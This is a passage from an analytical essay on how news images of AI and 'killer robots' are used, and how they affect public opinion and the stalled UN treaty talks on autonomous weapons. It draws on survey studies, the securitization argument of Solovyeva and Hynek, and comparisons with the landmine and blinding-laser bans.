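| Computers | 9% | 13% |

The humans pictured were usually the people the articles were about. Robots made up a smaller share of the pictures in the later period, but a larger share of those robots fit the humanoid stereotype (97%, up from 80% in 2019). The researchers suggest that using ChatGPT may have led journalists to think of AI as an everyday computer program instead of a human-like machine.

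The number of pictured robots rose from about 35 to 67 even as their share fell, because coverage grew so much. The share also depends on which pictures are counted, since many show people and make no attempt to show AI itself. Among the objects that represent AI directly, robots made up roughly four in ten in 2019 and three in ten later. A critic who notices only pictures of AI will therefore see robots far more often than the 7% suggests.

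This may partly reconcile two earlier studies that seem to conflict. *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort images from the AITopics website into ten clusters. According to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, robots were the most common type and increased between 2015 and 2019. Kong (2019) found people in 72% of the AI news photographs in *The New York Times* and 85% of those in *China Daily*, but when a photograph showed an AI application, the application was typically a humanoid robot.

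The German figures deserve more weight than those of Zhai and colleagues, whose paper doesn't name all the news outlets or explain the automated coding in detail. But the German figures cover only one country's quality press and end five months after the 2023 extinction statement. More importantly for Terminator imagery, the coders recorded what a picture showed but not its style, so a friendly white robot and a red-eyed skeleton both counted as humanoids. The study also doesn't report separate figures for stories about extinction, where the skeleton seems most likely to appear.

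The articles are less negative about AI than the complaints about Terminator pictures imply. Weber (2025), in *Public Images of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study by Colin Garvey, who had often heard AI researchers blame public concern on negative coverage and Terminator imagery. Garvey examined well over 3,000 media articles and found that only about a quarter were negative about AI. Articles in the German sample most often presented AI as an opportunity in both periods.

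Robot pictures persist in news stories partly because they are convenient. The Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* presents abstract robot pictures as a seemingly safe option for newsrooms, although the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem argues that they confuse readers when the technology in the story has nothing to do with robots. Image generators may now reinforce the habit. In an example posted on AIhub, ChatGPT was asked in January 2025 for an image of "Artificial Intelligence" and produced a humanoid with metallic parts and a glowing, transparent brain, lit in blue and pink. This is the stock robot of technology pages, and it would look out of place under a headline about human extinction because it has no gun or red eyes.

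## Do killer-robot images change opinion or policy?

Hansen's method can show by interpretation that a picture presents something as a threat, but finding out whether an audience accepts it as one takes surveys, experiments or a record of what governments did afterwards. Killer-robot pictures have at least two audiences, the public and the governments that would negotiate a treaty, and they may react differently. A picture could alarm newspaper readers without influencing diplomats. A government could also back a treaty even if it didn't believe that humanity was in danger.

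### What surveys have tested

Critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of scaremongering even before its launch in 2013. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using scare tactics to simplify complex issues. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replied on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that the accusation makes sense only if the term "killer robots" makes people fear the weapons more. She had tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens.

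In a survey of 1,000 people, half answered a first question in dry military language about weapons, while the other half answered a version about "lethal robots", which suggested soldiers rather than equipment. A second question used "autonomous weapons" for half and "killer robots" for the other half. The wording made almost no difference, and any difference was within the margin of error. Most respondents opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly. Most also supported the idea of a campaign for a ban, whichever name was used.

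With 500 people in each group, a survey like this can miss a shift of up to about six percentage points, so it is evidence against a large effect of the name but doesn't rule out a small one. A commenter on the post worried instead that the name might make the subject look silly rather than frightening. Carpenter answered that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little sign of either. But her questions measured support and opposition, and someone can oppose killer robots while still thinking them too far-fetched to deserve a government's time.

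Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested science fiction's effect on opinion more directly, in an experiment published in 2018 and summarised for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was already on their minds, and half answered them afterwards. The experiment also compared the two names for the weapons.

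Neither the name used nor the question order had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

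The link between watching these films and opposing killer robots is only a correlation, since Young and Carpenter could not control which films people had seen. People who already distrust military robots may enjoy films that match their views. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order. This effect also fits Hansen's point that images draw on earlier images, since devoted viewers have more of them to recall.

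Young and Carpenter describe their results as being about "killer robot images" and conclude that superficial exposure to killer-robot memes does not shape attitudes. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which did not show participants any images. Asking people whether they have seen a film is a weak substitute for showing them a picture of a killer robot.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that public support for autonomous weapons rises when a survey presents them as more necessary. In Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that all of Horowitz's scenarios except the baseline favoured the weapons. She argued that Horowitz would have protested if researchers had instead primed people with weapons that turned on their masters or slaughtered civilians. She thought that plain questions reveal most about what the public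 thinks. Horowitz replied on Duck of Minerva (2016) that he wanted to know how the frames people were likely to meet in politics would affect their opposition, rather than to measure their attitudes without that context.

Both positions are reasonable, because Carpenter asked what people think now and Horowitz asked what they might think after a political argument. Horowitz's question is more relevant to pictures, since a press picture almost always comes with a story. His result suggests that a story about why an army needs the weapon can change opinion, while renaming the weapon does not. Carpenter's imagined counter-example, a weapon that turns on its masters, is more or less the plot of the Terminator films, so it would test Terminator imagery better than another comparison of labels.

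These American studies varied names, question order or written scenarios, and one recorded which films people had seen, but none varied the pictures people saw. A direct test would pair the same article with a Terminator still, a drone photograph or no picture, then ask readers how urgent the problem is and whether they want a treaty. It would also need a separate version for articles about rogue AI, where the still means something different.

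Research outside the United States has concentrated on stories. *From the Reel to the Real*, a chapter on India by Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan in Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), sets out the main narratives about AI in English-language Western fiction and non-fiction. It also uses four narratives of weaponised AI in a survey that covers how familiar people are with them. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, by Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), compares France, India, Japan and the United States. A survey about narratives cannot isolate the added effect of images.

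An Ipsos poll in December 2018 found that 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed killer robots. Any alarming pictures meant to win over the public were therefore aimed at people who mostly agreed already, while the campaign's difficulty has been with governments.

### The argument that science fiction backfired

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, argue that alarming imagery has made that difficulty worse. They first ask why the campaign had no treaty after ten years, even though it had brought together almost 200 organisations and won over thousands of experts and more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize laureates. Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each won a ban in much less time.

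Their explanation is over-securitization, in which actors, deliberately or not, make a problem appear far more urgent and important than expert debate would suggest. They study the whole campaign, including its reports, open letters and allies, and treat pictures as arguments within that material. They describe two mechanisms by which success at raising alarm can work against a ban.

One mechanism Solovyeva and Hynek describe is hybridization, in which authority to define a threat spreads as more people join a cause, and the message becomes less consistent. More than 4,500 researchers signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, and later 247 organisations and over 3,000 individuals pledged not to help develop them. UN officials, the Red Cross, journalists and even survey respondents became part of the effort. They think experts lost some of their standing as impartial judges when they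 became advocates.

Researchers have found that supporters of a ban contradict one another on basic points. Human Rights Watch's definition is broad enough to include a weapon that attacks only radars, while Amnesty International's requires human targets. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots did not yet exist, but according to the website Stop Autonomous Weapons, they already did. Supporters also disagreed over whether such a weapon has to use AI. Opponents could exploit these contradictions. Russia told the UN talks in 2017 that the lack of working samples was the main problem, and China pointed out in 2018 that the weapons had no clear and agreed definition.

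The other mechanism is grafting, attaching a new cause to something people already fear or condemn. Solovyeva and Hynek take the term from Richard Price, who used it to explain how campaigners tied landmines to the existing taboo on chemical weapons. They find autonomous weapons tied to weapons of mass destruction, to racial and gender bias in algorithms, and to the fear that AI will turn on its makers. They call the link with the Terminator diagonal grafting because it crosses from weapons law into popular culture. In 2017, for example, the BBC ran a Terminator-like picture, acknowledging the science-fiction feel but adding that "reality is catching up". Two years later, *Forbes* captioned a very similar picture as the reality of autonomous weapons.

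Each of these links gives an opponent something to deny. A government can answer a warning about AI in general by saying that AI also improves medical diagnosis, and a warning about Skynet by ruling Skynet out, as Robert Work had done in 2016. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, used the film to criticize the campaign in New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*. He asked who could discuss the weapons without thinking of Skynet, and accused activists of building their public message around it. He then asked, in a passage that Solovyeva and Hynek quote, "If that's what is meant by 'killer robots', who wouldn't be opposed to them?"

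Ford's accusation is only partly fair. Solovyeva and Hynek themselves conclude that the mass media did most of the diagonal grafting, against the campaign's efforts. One of the campaign's earliest statements quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey as saying that killer robots were not self-willed Terminators. But the campaign did choose its name. Carpenter wrote in the comments on her Duck of Minerva post that people in the campaigning community had told her the label had always been more about engaging the media, and she thought it had worked. The campaigners got the coverage they wanted, but then had to disown the pictures that came with it.

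There is little evidence that the imagery changed any government's position. Solovyeva and Hynek analyse a selection of statements, which they acknowledge is not exhaustive, and they did not interview diplomats or test the imagery on audiences. In the statements they quote, Russia and China complain about definitions and missing prototypes, and don't mention a film. Ford does, but his government already opposed a treaty, and without Skynet he could have made the same complaint about definitions. The article shows that the imagery was useful to opponents of a treaty, but not whether they would have behaved differently without it.

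Solovyeva and Hynek also treat the Terminator mainly as a source of fear, but American officials can use it for other purposes. According to a summary of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on science-fiction tropes, US defence officials refer to popular culture to explain the stakes, risks and military uses of AI. These references may draw attention away from more mundane uses such as data analysis. The series also has a reassuring robot, a machine that people reprogram in *Terminator 2* and send back in time to protect a boy.

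American diplomats have presented autonomy in weapons in a similar way. In a paper submitted to the UN talks in March 2018, the United States described how AI could make commanders more aware of civilians and help weapons hit military targets with less risk to bystanders. A viewer who remembers the second film may associate the Terminator with a machine that obeys orders and protects the innocent, which is close to what the armed forces say they want. The similarity does not prove that anyone at the State Department had the film in mind.

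### Landmines and lasers

The landmine campaign is a difficult case for the theory of over-securitization. It involved more than a thousand organisations, so it was at least as hybrid as the campaign against killer robots. It was also highly emotional and linked its cause to weapons of mass destruction. Yet governments agreed a ban in 1997 after 14 months of negotiation. Having many voices and invoking fears of other weapons are therefore not enough to defeat a campaign. Solovyeva and Hynek would accept this, because they limit their claim to weapons that are unusually complex and already surrounded by science fiction. The weapons' complexity may therefore be the main obstacle for the campaign against killer robots.

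Landmine campaigners could show photographs of people who had lost limbs, alongside data from field hospitals. In Hansen's terms, the photographs showed the persecuted referent object, and the injuries showed which weapon had caused them. A photograph of someone killed by a drone does not show whether the drone was autonomous or piloted. Autonomous weapons are also harder to define as a category than landmines, because engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon and an operator may be able to switch it on and off. Both problems would remain even if the press stopped using Terminator images.

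The ban on blinding lasers is a closer parallel, because governments adopted it in 1995, before armies had used the weapons widely. Campaigners had few victims to photograph, but everyone could imagine the injury, and Solovyeva and Hynek think stigma worked because the harm was well defined. The history of the ban also supports some of their argument. In the 1970s, diplomats discussed lasers as future weapons, which made them seem less urgent than napalm. Progress came later, when the technology was more advanced and governments considered lasers separately. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and tried to persuade governments rather than shame them publicly. This resembles the expert debate with modest aims that Solovyeva and Hynek recommend for autonomous weapons.

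But the laser ban also depended on the consent of the United States, which at first opposed it, then became a leading supporter and secured a narrow text that covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States lost little by giving up such weapons. The major powers have much more to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons, which could react faster, put fewer soldiers at risk and include drones that keep working when an enemy jams their signals. This difference in military value is the obvious alternative to any explanation based on imagery.

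### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which they added the laser ban. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. A group of government experts finished its work in September 2026 with an agreed text. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. As a founder of the campaign, it has an interest in saying so, but an agreed text does make it harder to blame the deadlock on unclear definitions.

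The next step was the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026. States were due to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). On the opening day, Edwards reported that the United States was expected to oppose treaty negotiations (2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

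The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the convention's 128 parties will keep talking until 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relying on a report in *The Guardian*, says the last session ran through the night and ended shortly before 5am on Saturday 21 November. States agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not carry any legal obligations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

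This outcome fits the rival explanation better than the theory that science fiction backfired. In 2017, a Russian diplomat dismissed autonomous weapons as a problem for the distant future. By November 2026, Deen was attributing the calls for a treaty to the growing use of such weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. The illustrations had also partly shifted from science fiction to real weapons. NPR's report on the failed talks, Foulkes's *Killer robots* (2026), carried a photograph of a Ukrainian long-range attack drone at launch, though Travers's article still used a stock picture with the file name "killer-robots-army". If the futuristic look of the threat had been the main obstacle, several years of drone warfare should have weakened Russia's resistance, but they did not.

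The imagery also did not stop other governments from joining the cause. About 30 had called for a ban by early 2020, and the campaign now counts 130 in favour of binding rules. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a government can support binding rules without wanting a complete ban. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with a stigma that drives governments away. It does not prove that the pictures persuaded them either, since the wars gave governments plenty of reason to act.

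Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. Those countries moved to a separate process, led by Canada, in which a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, and they concluded a treaty without China, India and Russia, which stayed away. Opposition from military powers can therefore block a treaty in the CCW but not necessarily elsewhere, although a treaty made elsewhere would not bind the states that refused to join. Leaving the CCW would also test Solovyeva and Hynek's argument more fairly. If 130 governments could act without Russia's consent and still could not agree on what to ban, confusion over killer robots would be a much stronger explanation for the lack of a treaty than it is now.
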